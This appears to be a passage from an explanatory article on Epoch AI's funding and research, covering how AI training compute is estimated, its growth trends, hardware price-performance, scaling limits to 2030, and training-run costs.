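Epoch's main funder is still Open Philanthropy, which has renamed itself Coefficient Giving. The grants listed in Epoch AI's *Our funding* add up to about $48 million, including $22.7 million in October 2026. Epoch now also does paid work for governments, investors and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. It says it seeks full editorial control over anything it publishes from this work and that it doesn't lobby. It also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks.

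One of these contracts damaged trust in Epoch's independence. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, a set of difficult math problems for testing AI, and Epoch disclosed OpenAI's funding only to contributors who asked. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), Sevilla called this a mistake and promised to disclose funders in future. He also acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access to the problems had reduced confidence in its models' scores.

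By then, Sevilla described a broader mission of improving society's understanding of where AI is heading. Several founders had left. Hobbhahn started Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, and Besiroglu and three other employees left to found Mechanize, a company that creates data for automating work. Heim has also left.

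## Estimating training compute and its growth

Training compute is the product of two inputs that Cotra forecast separately, the money spent on the largest training run and the computation a dollar buys, so its growth is a check on both forecasts together. Her figures imply that compute for the largest run would grow about 5.3x a year until 2025 and about 1.9x a year after that. Researchers can test this without knowing what any run cost, as long as developers publish enough about a model to work out its training compute.

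### Counting operations

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains the two methods that OpenAI used in 2018. The first is to count the arithmetic operations. A language model reads text as tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. In a dense network, which uses all its parameters on every input, each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition per token, so running the network forward takes 2 FLOP per parameter per token.

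Training also requires a backward pass, which works out how to change each parameter to reduce the error. Each layer needs two calculations, one for how the error depends on its parameters and one for how it depends on its inputs, and each costs about as much as the forward pass. This adds 4 FLOP per parameter, so:

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

If developers train a model on the same data several times, its tokens count each time. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, according to AI Tower's *Compute FLOPs*, an unsigned reference page. That gives 6 × 1.75e11 × 3e11, or 3.15e23 FLOP.

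The formula fails for networks that use their parameters unevenly. A convolutional network, a common design for image recognition, applies the same parameters at many points in an image, so it performs far more than 2 FLOP per parameter. A mixture-of-experts model performs fewer because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the formula should include only those.

Epoch AI's layer-by-layer count for the original transformer of 2017 shows how much such details can matter. A forward pass takes 3.1e8 FLOP per token, and training covered 300,000 batches of 25,000 tokens. Multiplying these together, and then by three to include the backward pass, gives 7.0e18 FLOP. The shortcut, applied to the model's 213 million parameters, gives 9.6e18, 37% too high. Nearly all of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters that the network only looks up, to convert words into numbers.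 Without them, the shortcut gives 6.8e18. In a model as large as GPT-3, these parameters are too small a share of the total to matter.

### Multiplying chips by time

The second method needs no knowledge of the network:

**training compute = number of chips × training time × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization**

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that they achieve. They fall short of the peak because they sometimes wait for data from memory or from each other.

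Epoch AI's *Estimation*, part of the documentation for its database, uses chip time to estimate the training compute of ImageGPT, an OpenAI model that generates images. OpenAI reported that training took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on one Nvidia V100 chip. It did not report the precision or utilization, so Epoch AI assumed half precision, at which the V100 has a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s, and 30% utilization. The resulting estimate is 8.1e21 FLOP.

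One can also run the calculation in reverse to find utilization. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 72 days, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024). Each chip has a peak of about 1e15 FLOP/s, so the cluster could have performed about 1e26 FLOP in that time. Epoch AI's figure for the training run is 4e25 FLOP, which implies 40% utilization.

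Epoch AI prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because this avoids having to guess the utilization. Its guide suggests assuming a utilization of 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. Reported values include 25% for GPT-3, 43% to 52% for a team from Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft that was trying to maximise it, and 56.5% for Google's LaMDA.

For its 2022 dataset, however, the team often assumed only 10%, as it disclosed in a footnote to Epoch AI's *Compute trends across three eras of machine learning* (2022). That may be fair for academics who made little effort to optimise their code, and Cotra used the same figure for such projects. But if a system actually ran at 30%, the dataset lists only a third of its true compute. If this happened mainly with older systems, growth would also look slightly too fast.

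### How large the errors are

The full paper behind that summary, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022), is the main source on long-run growth in training compute. Sevilla and colleagues expected most of their estimates to be accurate within a factor of about two, having applied both methods to a few papers and found differences of about that size. To see how such errors affected growth rates, they refitted their trend lines 1,000 times on random resamples of the data, multiplying each estimate by a random factor between a half and two. Errors of this size hardly change the slope over a decade in which compute grew by a factor of millions.

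They matter much more for an individual model, especially if its developer has published little. Epoch AI now gives each entry one of three grades, and intends each range to be a 90% interval.

| Grade | Range around the estimate | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3x either way | The developer reported the figure, or everything needed except utilization |
| Likely | 10x either way | Some important details are ambiguous |
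| Speculative | 31x either way | Training time and hardware are mostly educated guesses |

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2e25 FLOP, but grades the estimate "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the grade means the true figure could be anywhere from 6e23 to 6e26 FLOP, or 2 to 2,000 times GPT-3's compute. But Epoch AI bases the grade on whichever is least certain of the model's compute, parameter count and dataset size, so the compute estimate may be more certain than the grade suggests.

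For some models, Epoch AI has so little information that it estimates compute from test scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute to models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the other model's score. This works badly if that model uses much better algorithms than the ones used to fit the curve. Epoch AI therefore compared the leading language models of 2024 only with models about as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 or better. It also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, since that would be circular.

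Throughout its database, Epoch AI leaves experiments and abandoned runs out of the compute figures, since developers rarely report them, and counts an operation on 8-bit numbers the same as one on 32-bit numbers. An H100 performs about twice as many operations per second at 8 bits as at 16, so a company that switches from 16 bits to 8 can roughly double its FLOP count on the same chips in the same time.

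### Three eras

Sevilla and colleagues collected data on 123 systems from 1952 to 2022, about three times as many as any earlier dataset of training compute. They chose systems by much the same criteria as in their work on parameter counts. Systems from 2020 onwards hadn't had time to gather citations, so they chose those more subjectively.

| Trend | Systems | Doubling time | 95% interval | Growth per year |
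|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deep learning, 1952 to 2010 | 19 | 21.3 months | 17.0 to 29.3 | 1.5x |
| Deep learning, 2010 to 2022, without the largest systems | 72 | 5.7 months | 4.3 to 9.0 | 4.3x |
| Large-scale systems, September 2015 to 2022 | 16 | 9.9 months | 7.7 to 17.1 | 2.3x |

Training compute roughly kept pace with Moore's law until about 2010, then began doubling about every six months, without a sudden jump. Researchers were already training large networks on GPUs before AlexNet in 2012, which many people treat as the start of the deep learning era. Starting the trend in 2012 instead of 2010 barely changes its slope. Vision and language systems followed similar trends, with doubling times of 6.0 and 4.8 months, while game-playing systems had no consistent trend.

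Two summaries of the paper give very different figures for the total growth. Heim (2023), a summary with the same title as the paper, gives a 55-million-fold increase over 12 years, the result of doubling every 5.6 months. The summary on Epoch AI's website gives a ten-billion-fold increase, which is far too large for the stated doubling time and probably comes from comparing a small system from 2010 with the largest from 2022.

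The third trend is the most doubtful. It begins with AlphaGo, DeepMind's first Go program, in late 2015. The researchers who identified the trend decided by eye which systems belonged to it, then chose a statistical threshold that would select roughly the same ones. They say 13 systems could reasonably have been classified either way. Lowering the threshold to include 32 systems instead of 20 lengthened the doubling time only from 10.3 to 11.6 months. But a line through the highest points in any scattered data will lie above a line through the rest, so this small change doesn't show that the large systems form a separate group.

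The remaining systems provided better evidence, because their compute grew at nearly the same rate before and after 2016. The team also thought that companies had suddenly become willing to spend far more on a few flagship projects, but wrote that they were "not confident in the distinction".

### Why the result was slower than OpenAI's

OpenAI had found a doubling time of 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. When Sevilla and colleagues restricted their data to the period from AlexNet to AlphaZero, they got 3.7 months from 31 systems. So the two groups' estimates for individual systems can't have differed much. The groups differed in the period they covered and the systems they included in the trend.

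For the 62 systems after AlphaZero, compute doubled every 4.5 months. Yet over the whole period from 2012 to 2022, it doubled every 5.7 months, more slowly than in either half. This happened because the first trend line ends at about 1e21 FLOP, while the second starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower. A few very large systems, including DeepMind's Go programs, pulled up the end of the first line. Without the large-scale systems, it ends at 1e20.

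Sevilla and colleagues thought the difference was best explained by OpenAI having mixed two trends, though they also considered a single trend that slowed after 2017. Alex Lyzhov had already argued in 2021 that growth had stalled, since GPT-3 used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had three years earlier. Under either explanation, analysts who extrapolated OpenAI's trend beyond 2018 expected compute to grow much faster than it did.

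### How the rate depends on the models

By May 2024 the team had three times as many estimates. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models grows by 4-5x per year* repeats the analysis on several selections of AI models. It defines a "frontier" model as one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was released.

| Models | Period | Growth per year | 90% interval | Doubling time |
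|---|---|---|---|---|
| All notable models | 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1x | 3.7x to 4.6x | 5.9 months |
| Frontier models | 2010 to May 2024 | 5.3x | 4.9x to 5.7x | 5.0 months |
| Frontier models without AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | After 2018 | 4.2x | 3.6x to 4.9x | 5.8 months |
| Frontier models with both | After 2018 | 3.3x | 2.8x to 4.1x | 7.0 months |
| All notable language models | June 2017 to May 2024 | 9.5x | 7.4x to 12.2x | 3.7 months |
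| Ten largest language models at each date | Mid-2020 to May 2024 | 5.0x | 3.1x to 7.3x | 5.2 months |

Two Go programs account for the difference between annual growth rates of 4.2x and 3.3x. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by about 1,300 and the second by about 390. Epoch AI excluded the programs because most of their compute went into playing simulated games to generate training data, which was unusual in machine learning at the time.

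Training compute for language models grew so quickly because they were catching up. They started with far less compute than the largest systems in other fields and reached the frontier around 2020, when GPT-3 came out. After that, compute for the largest language models could only grow as fast as the frontier. Extrapolating the 9.5x trend assumes that the catching up could continue.

Epoch AI summarised all this as growth in training compute of 4x to 5x a year. As a check, it extrapolated from GPT-3's 3e23 FLOP in May 2020 to the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Growth of 4x a year gives 1e25 FLOP and 5x gives 3e25, and its estimate for GPT-4 is 2e25. But Epoch AI had chosen those rates using data that included GPT-4. With only the data available when GPT-3 came out, it would have found growth of 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for frontier models, which predict about 8e24 and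 7e25 FLOP. Forecasters in 2020 could therefore have predicted GPT-4's compute to within an order of magnitude, but not much better.

Later estimates are similar. The September 2025 edition of Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* gives growth of 4.4x a year for notable models since 2010. In 2026, Epoch AI put growth for frontier language models since 2020 at roughly 5x a year, with a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. It found no significant difference in the result when it used the top 5 or top 15 models instead of the top 10.

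This growth rate is close to the 5.3x a year implied by Cotra's assumptions up to 2025. The match doesn't show that she was right about spending and prices separately, because an error in one could have cancelled an error in the other.

The largest run on Epoch AI's list in 2026 was still Grok 4, which xAI trained with about 5e26 FLOP and released in July 2025. That is roughly 1,700 times the compute of GPT-3, which came out five years earlier, or growth of 4.3x a year. If the largest run had kept growing at 5x a year, it would have reached about 2.5e27 FLOP by July 2026. Either nobody had trained a model that large, or somebody had and outsiders couldn't estimate its compute.

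### Whether the growth can last until 2030

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examines whether it is technically possible for training compute to keep growing 4x a year. Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by the end of the decade.

| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts (GW) | 1e28 to 3e29 FLOP |
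| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 FLOP |
| Chips | The equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 1e29 to 5e30 FLOP |
| Training data | The equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 FLOP |
| Latency | n/a | 3e30 to 1e32 FLOP |

"Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?" (Epoch AI, 2024) concluded that a training run of about 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times its estimate of GPT-4's training compute, about the same as the increase from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In its projections, power runs short first, followed by chips.

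To estimate how much power such a run would need, Epoch AI started with Llama 3.1 405B, whose 16,000 chips required 27 megawatts, including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2e29 FLOP is 5,000 times larger. By 2030, more efficient chips might do four times as much work per unit of energy, and 8-bit arithmetic might double that. Spreading the work over three times as many days would cut the power needed at any moment by another factor of three. Together these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts.

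Epoch AI then estimated how much power one company could get. It thought American data centre capacity might grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030. Other uses would take about 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the largest company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for one training run, the run would have 8 GW. That is more than the 6 GW needed, but the estimate multiplies several rough guesses, and its range of 2 to 45 GW includes values well below 6.

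Latency sets the most distant limit. Networks learn from data in batches, and each batch has to go through every layer and back before the next can start. This takes some minimum time no matter how many chips a company has. Companies can put more data in each batch, but beyond a certain size the extra examples contribute less and less to learning.

The paper assesses what is physically feasible and mostly leaves open whether anyone would want to invest the hundreds of billions of dollars required. Epoch AI's 2025 follow-up, *AI in 2030*, again concludes that the trends can continue. It lists the most credible reasons they might not as a change in investor sentiment, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research.

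Two years after the first report, its estimate for power at a single site looks cautious. The largest data centre Epoch AI knew of in 2026, built by Amazon for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 GW of power, already above the low end of the report's range for 2030. Its computing power equals that of roughly 700,000 H100s. A 100-day training run using the whole site at 40% utilization would perform about 2.4e27 FLOP, five times Grok 4's training compute.

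The record for computing power at one site has been doubling every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, an index of its recent findings. At that rate, a single site could complete a 100-day training run of 2e29 FLOP by around 2030. Companies have also begun to train models across several sites. Lockwood, in *GPT 4.5*, quotes OpenAI's chief system architect, Amin Tootoonchian, as saying that no single cluster had enough compute to train that model.

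The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024, half as fast as frontier training compute. Leading companies have so far outpaced the growth in supply by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If that share doubled every year, they would be using all of it by about 2027. Epoch AI expects that well before then, the growth of the top companies' compute will depend more directly on how fast the world makes chips.

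Training compute could still reach 2e29 FLOP by the end of 2030 if its growth slowed somewhat. Starting from Grok 4 in July 2025, that would require growth of only about 3x a year.

### What has weakened the measure

Epoch AI's methods depend on developers publishing details, which the most important developers have become less willing to do. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues listed undisclosed models as one possible reason why growth among the largest systems seemed slow. Epoch AI's *Please Report Your Compute* asks researchers to report their compute consistently, partly so that others can tell how much progress comes from scale and how much from better algorithms. But GPT-4's developer didn't disclose the model's compute, so Epoch AI had to rely on second-hand reports. Missing a model at the top of the list distorts a frontier trend more than missing one in the middle, because the trend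 is based on so few models.

The link between training compute and a model's importance has weakened. Each of OpenAI's earlier GPT releases used roughly 100 times more compute than the one before, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer. GPT-5 would have needed about 1e27 FLOP to continue that pattern, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that it probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor.

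GPT-4.5 had used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4 in pre-training, the first and usually largest stage, in which a model learns to predict text. The result disappointed some people. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed that OpenAI considered the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic. For GPT-5, OpenAI used a smaller model and put more effort into post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model uses what it has learned. The blogger tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, found that GPT-4.5 had improved about as much as its compute predicted, and argued that companies had found cheaper ways to improve models. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute again. A dip of one generation may therefore be weak evidence about the long-run trend, but a leading company's newest model is no longer always the one it trained with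 the most compute.

Post-training also makes compute harder to estimate. Much of it is now reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training reinforces the successful ones. Generating the attempts takes forward passes without backward ones, so six times parameters times tokens is no longer the right formula. To count the operations, an outsider would need to know how many attempts the model made and how long they were, and companies seldom publish either. AlphaGo Zero also spent most of its compute generating its own training data. Epoch AI excluded it as an unusual case in 2024, but such an exclusion is harder to justify when leading language models are partly trained in a similar way.

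Companies can also get better answers from a trained model by letting it generate more text before it responds. The database's figure for training compute excludes this inference compute, the computation used to run a model after training. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, grew 4.6x in a year, while total computing capacity grew 2.6x.

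Even within a company's research budget, the final training run may be a small part. According to Epoch AI, media reports suggest that most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments. Cotra had allowed for something like this by assuming that a whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as its final run. The database records only the final run, so it can't show whether that ratio is changing.

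Partly for these reasons, Epoch AI now also tracks chip sales, the size of data centres and the total compute each leading company uses. Outsiders can estimate some of this without the companies' help, for example from satellite images and building permits. However, these figures aren't enough to work out how much of a company's compute went into any particular model.

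## Hardware price-performance

Cotra forecast that hardware price-performance, the amount of computation a dollar buys, would double every 2.5 years. Growth in training compute reflects both spending and prices, so checking her forecast requires measuring price-performance separately.

### From a price tag to FLOP per dollar

For a chip that a company buys outright, the calculation is:

**FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds in use ÷ purchase price**

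Nvidia's H100 has a peak of 9.9e14 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023). AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Publications*, but large customers negotiate their prices privately. Cotra spread a chip's price over two years of use, or 6.3e7 seconds, and Epoch AI kept that assumption. At 40% utilization, an H100 performs 2.5e22 FLOP in that time. If it costs $30,000, that is 8.3e17 FLOP per dollar.

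| Change to the example | FLOP per dollar |
|---|---|
| No change | 8.3e17 |
| Price of $20,000 | 1.2e18 |
| Four years of use | 1.7e18 |
| 20% utilization | 4.2e17 |
| 70% utilization | 1.5e18 |
| 8-bit whole numbers | 1.7e18 |
| 32-bit numbers, without tensor cores | 5.6e16 |

The two utilization figures are the ends of the range that Epoch AI considers normal for training. Number format makes the largest difference. The same chip at the same price delivers 30 times more operations per dollar on 8-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones, so a figure for FLOP per dollar is hard to interpret unless the number format is given.

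The formula also leaves out electricity, cooling and buildings. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), a public chart of Epoch AI's figures, leaves them out too. Rental prices include these costs, but they also include the cloud provider's profit. Google's TPUs had no purchase price at the time of Epoch AI's 2023 study because Google only rented them out. For such chips, Epoch AI started from the rental price and assumed that 40% of it was profit.

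Studies of long-run trends usually divide peak FLOP/s by price, leaving out utilization and hardware lifetime. This gives the same growth rate as including them, as long as both stay constant.

### The trend across 470 GPUs

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu, two of Epoch AI's founders, set out to measure this trend with more data than anyone had used before. Earlier estimates of how long price-performance takes to improve tenfold ranged from about 5 to 15 years. For Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance*, they merged a list of 223 GPUs from the Median Group, a small research organisation, with one of 413 GPUs from a 2019 paper by Sun and colleagues. They removed duplicates and GPUs released before 2006, because older GPUs couldn't easily run general-purpose programs and the researchers couldn't check their figures against manufacturers' data sheets. That left 470 GPUs, the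 newest from 2021.

| GPUs | Number | Doubling time of FLOP/s per dollar | 95% interval | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 470 | 2.46 years | 2.24 to 2.72 | 0.12 OOMs |
| Those with 16-bit figures, measured at 16 bits | 91 | 2.30 years | 1.69 to 3.62 | 0.13 OOMs |
| Those common in machine learning | 26 | 2.07 years | 1.54 to 3.13 | 0.15 OOMs |
| The best value in each month | 57 | 2.95 years | 2.54 to 3.52 | 0.10 OOMs |

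Price-performance looks to have improved faster for machine-learning GPUs, but with only 26 of them, the difference from the full set is not statistically significant. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu also suspected that some of the difference came from changes in which GPUs researchers bought. The older GPUs in this group offered middling value for their time, while the newer ones were among the best available. That change alone would make the group's trend steeper than the market's.

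The slower rate for the best GPU of each month is statistically significant, but it may not suit a forecast about the largest training runs. "Best" here means the most 32-bit FLOP/s per dollar, and the GPUs that rank highest on that measure aren't necessarily the ones AI companies want. In the 2023 study, the highest-ranked GPU was a gaming card, AMD's Radeon RX 7900 XTX. Large training runs need thousands of chips that can exchange data quickly, and a gaming card is much less suited to that.

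Hobbhahn and Besiroglu settled on a doubling time of 2.5 years for price-performance and considered anything below two years or above three implausible. To check their selection, they looked at 1,848 GPUs whose speed they knew, whether or not they knew the price, and found nearly the same growth in speed as among the 470 they had selected.

The choice between these rates has only a slight effect on Cotra's model. In the worked example, where the largest training run becomes big enough in 2038, using the fastest rate in the table instead of the slowest makes the date a year and a half earlier.

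### Gains from shorter numbers

The 2023 study covers 47 chips that researchers had used for notable AI systems since 2010. Their price-performance at 32-bit precision doubled every 2.1 years (interval 1.6 to 2.9), compared with 2.5 years for GPUs in general. But by then developers were increasingly training with 16-bit numbers, so the study also compared each chip's speed in different number formats.

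Numbers stored in fewer bits take up less memory, and the circuits that multiply them are smaller, so a manufacturer can fit more of these circuits on a chip. Tensor cores add to the gain by carrying out whole blocks of a matrix multiplication under one instruction. On average, chips were about 8 times faster using tensor cores at 16 bits than working at 32 bits without them, 13 times faster with 8-bit integers, and 18 times faster with 4-bit integers. The H100, which Nvidia optimised for formats with fewer bits, was 15 times faster at 16 bits and 30 times faster at 8 bits.

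Since 32-bit speed had been doubling every 2.3 years, an eightfold gain equals about seven years of ordinary progress. But a developer can make each switch only once. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which leaves only two more before a number is a single bit. Accuracy drops long before that, so developers often train in a longer format than they use to run the finished model.

Analysts who fit one line across several formats can therefore mistake a series of one-off gains for a lasting trend. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, claimed that GPUs improved 25-fold every five years, or doubled every 13 months. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) objects that this "Huang's law" covers only a few recent generations and switches from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers along the way, which gives nearly twice the progress the paper finds. Our World in Data avoids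 the problem by using 32-bit speed throughout, but this leaves out the formats developers now use for most of their work.

Epoch AI's hardware database has grown to more than 170 chips. *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* reports the latest rate from that database, which matches the rate in the 2023 study. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* reports faster rates, with 16-bit speed doubling every 1.44 years and 32-bit speed every 1.69, but it covers only NVIDIA's most expensive product line. Both sources measure speed per chip, so speed per dollar grows more slowly if each generation also costs more than the last.

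### How Cotra's price forecast fared

Cotra's 2.5-year doubling time almost exactly matches what Hobbhahn and Besiroglu found. The match was partly luck, because she had chosen the figure as a compromise between a slow recent decade and faster earlier ones. Their larger dataset showed no slow decade, since GPUs had improved at the 2.5-year rate for 15 years. Their study ends in 2021 and her forecast starts in 2025, so it supports her number as a description of the recent past and only indirectly as a prediction.

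Her estimate of the starting price was further off. When she revised her timelines in August 2022, she gave three reasons why computation was already cheaper than she had assumed. She had based her price on Nvidia's V100, when she should have used its successor, the A100. She had ignored the discounts that large buyers get. She also now thought that a well-run project would achieve utilization closer to a half than a third.

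A rough calculation reproduces the size of the correction. A V100 with a peak of 1.25e14 FLOP/s, rented for $1 an hour and run at a third of that peak, delivers 1.5e17 FLOP per dollar. Five years of Cotra's trend raises that to 6e17 by 2025. Her 2022 estimate for 2025 was 3.8e18, about six times higher. The change in utilization explains a factor of 1.5, which leaves a factor of about four for the newer chip and the discounts. In the worked example, starting six times lower would delay the date by about two years, so the starting level mattered more than the choice among Hobbhahn and Besiroglu's growth rates.

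She may have overcorrected with her revised figure of 3.8e18 FLOP per dollar. The $30,000 H100 delivers 8.3e17, less than a quarter of that. To exceed her figure, its owner would have to use it for four years instead of two, run it at 50% utilization and do all the arithmetic at 8 bits. A newer chip or a better price would close some of the gap, but her figure still looks optimistic for 2025.

### How long the trend can last

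At Cotra's rate, price-performance would take 50 years to reach her limit of six orders of magnitude of improvement. In a follow-up to their 2022 study, Hobbhahn and Besiroglu projected that GPU performance would run into physical limits much sooner, around 2030.

If FLOP per dollar stopped rising in 2030, while spending and algorithmic efficiency kept growing at Cotra's rates, the date in the worked example would move from 2038 to 2042. This assumption is probably too pessimistic even if the projection is right, because chips that can't get faster can still get cheaper to make.

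The 2023 study shows which sources produced the earlier gains and which were already exhausted. Clock speeds hadn't changed significantly since 2010. Chips had grown slightly, but the largest had reached 858 square millimetres, the most that lithography machines can print in one exposure. Transistor counts were still doubling every 2.9 years. Computing speed doubled every 2.3 years, so better designs must have accounted for the difference.

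Nvidia has since got around the size limit by joining several pieces of silicon in one package and selling the result as a single GPU, as in its Blackwell generation. This makes a GPU faster without making silicon any cheaper per square millimetre, so speed per GPU has become a worse guide to price-performance. It also makes the 2030 projection harder to test, since what counts as one GPU has changed.

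### When memory matters more than arithmetic

All these figures count arithmetic, which is a reasonable basis for comparing chips when they spend most of their time calculating. Chips mostly do this in training, because they process many tokens at once. When running a finished model, they often spend much of their time waiting for data.

To produce one token, the chip has to read every parameter it uses from memory, and it performs only two operations with each. A 16-bit parameter takes up two bytes, so this comes to one FLOP per byte. An H100 can read 3.3e12 bytes a second and can perform 300 FLOP in the time it takes to read one byte. With a single user, it would therefore reach about 0.3% of its peak FLOP per second.

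Companies improve on this by serving many users at once, since the chip then reads the parameters only once for all of them. But the chip also has to store intermediate results for each user's text so far, to avoid processing that text again for every new token. These stored results, called the key-value cache, take up more memory as the text gets longer, and users with different texts can't share them. Once the memory is full, the chip can't take on more users, even if much of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

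AI agents make this worse because they work through long tasks in many small steps, each adding a little to a text that may already be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, describes how operators have to send each request to a machine that already holds the relevant cache, or move the cache quickly between machines. When the caches outgrow the fast memory next to the chip, some have to go into slower memory elsewhere. Peak FLOP/s does not measure how well a system routes requests or moves and stores caches.

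Memory has also improved more slowly than arithmetic. In the 2023 study, the amount of memory on a chip and the speed of reading from it doubled about every four years. At that rate, both grow sixfold in a decade, while 32-bit arithmetic speed grows 20-fold. By May 2026, memory made up nearly two-thirds of the component costs of AI chips, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its price counts the cost of memory but not its capacity or speed.

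In November 2026, Epoch AI introduced a different measure, the Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, assuming that each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones.

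By this measure, one of Nvidia's GB300 chips can do the work of eight of its older H200s, a far larger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit operations. Li applied the index to chip sales in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The capacity to run agents, summed over all AI chips sold to date, grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, with a 90% interval of 4.2 to 5.1. The chips' peak 8-bit capacity grew only 2.6-fold, so an average unit of peak capacity could do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier. Most of the difference came from Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which made up half of the peak capacity in mid-2026 but 73% of the capacity for agents.

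The index is a hardware calculation, and real systems can fall well short of it. When Epoch AI tested it with the open model Kimi K3, a GB300 achieved about half the predicted output. The ranking of chips also depends heavily on the workload. In SemiAnalysis's own benchmarks, a linked system of 72 GB300s achieved up to 65 times the performance of an H100 setup using the same number format, but that figure is for the most favourable case.

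Epoch AI expects growth to slow. The chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much capacity for agents as those sold a year earlier. If added capacity keeps growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI also expects a smaller gain from the next generation of chips, estimating that Nvidia's VR200 will serve about 2.2 times as many requests as a GB300.

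The index measures capacity but not price, so it can't replace FLOP per dollar in a model like Cotra's. But the speed at which chips generate text now also affects the cost of training, because models generate many attempts during reinforcement learning. Peak FLOP per dollar becomes a worse guide to the cost of a training run as a larger share of the run goes to generating these attempts.

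## Spending on training runs and how long they last

Cotra forecast that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025. AI companies rarely publish what a run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. Estimates for Google's PaLM range from about $3 million to $23 million, largely because some people price the chips as if Google had rented them and others as if it had bought them.

### Renting and owning

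The simplest way to estimate the cost of a training run is to multiply the chip-hours it took by the hourly price of renting a chip from a cloud provider. The largest developers own their chips or negotiate private deals, so this method probably overstates what they pay.

The alternative is to work out how much value the hardware loses during the run, since the chips remain useful afterwards. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that hardware loses value as fast as newer hardware improves, by 0.14 OOMs a year. A chip is then worth 72% of its price after a year. For a run much shorter than a year, this comes to:

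**amortized hardware cost ≈ value of the hardware at the start × length of the run in years × 0.32**

Suppose a developer buys a cluster for $800 million and starts a 90-day run a year later. By then the cluster is worth about $580 million, and the run uses up 8% of that value, or $46 million, not counting electricity. Cottier and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's hardware cost $800 million to buy and that its final training run cost $40 million, including electricity.

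| Method | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Amortized hardware and energy | Chips, servers, networking, electricity | Buildings, staff, data, experiments, failed runs |
| Cloud rental | The provider's costs and its profit | Staff, data, experiments, failed runs |
| Whole development | Amortized hardware and energy, plus staff, experiments and failed runs | Buildings, data |

### The first estimates

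Ben Cottier first estimated training costs in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). He didn't know the chip-hours for most systems, so he divided their training compute by FLOP per dollar, assuming that developers replaced chips after two years and ran them at 35% utilization. Across 124 systems from 2009 to 2022, the cost of the final training run grew 3.1x a year (0.49 orders of magnitude). Among 25 especially large systems since late 2015, it grew only 1.6x a year (0.2 orders of magnitude).

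The most expensive system in Cottier's data was Minerva, a Google language model for mathematics, at $3.3 million. Cottier thought such figures were too low. He had used the average price-performance of all GPUs, but the data centre GPUs in his sample delivered about 2.5 times less performance per dollar. Even when he used the prices of the actual chips, he guessed that true costs were about twice his estimates, with a range from 0.4 to 10 times those estimates.

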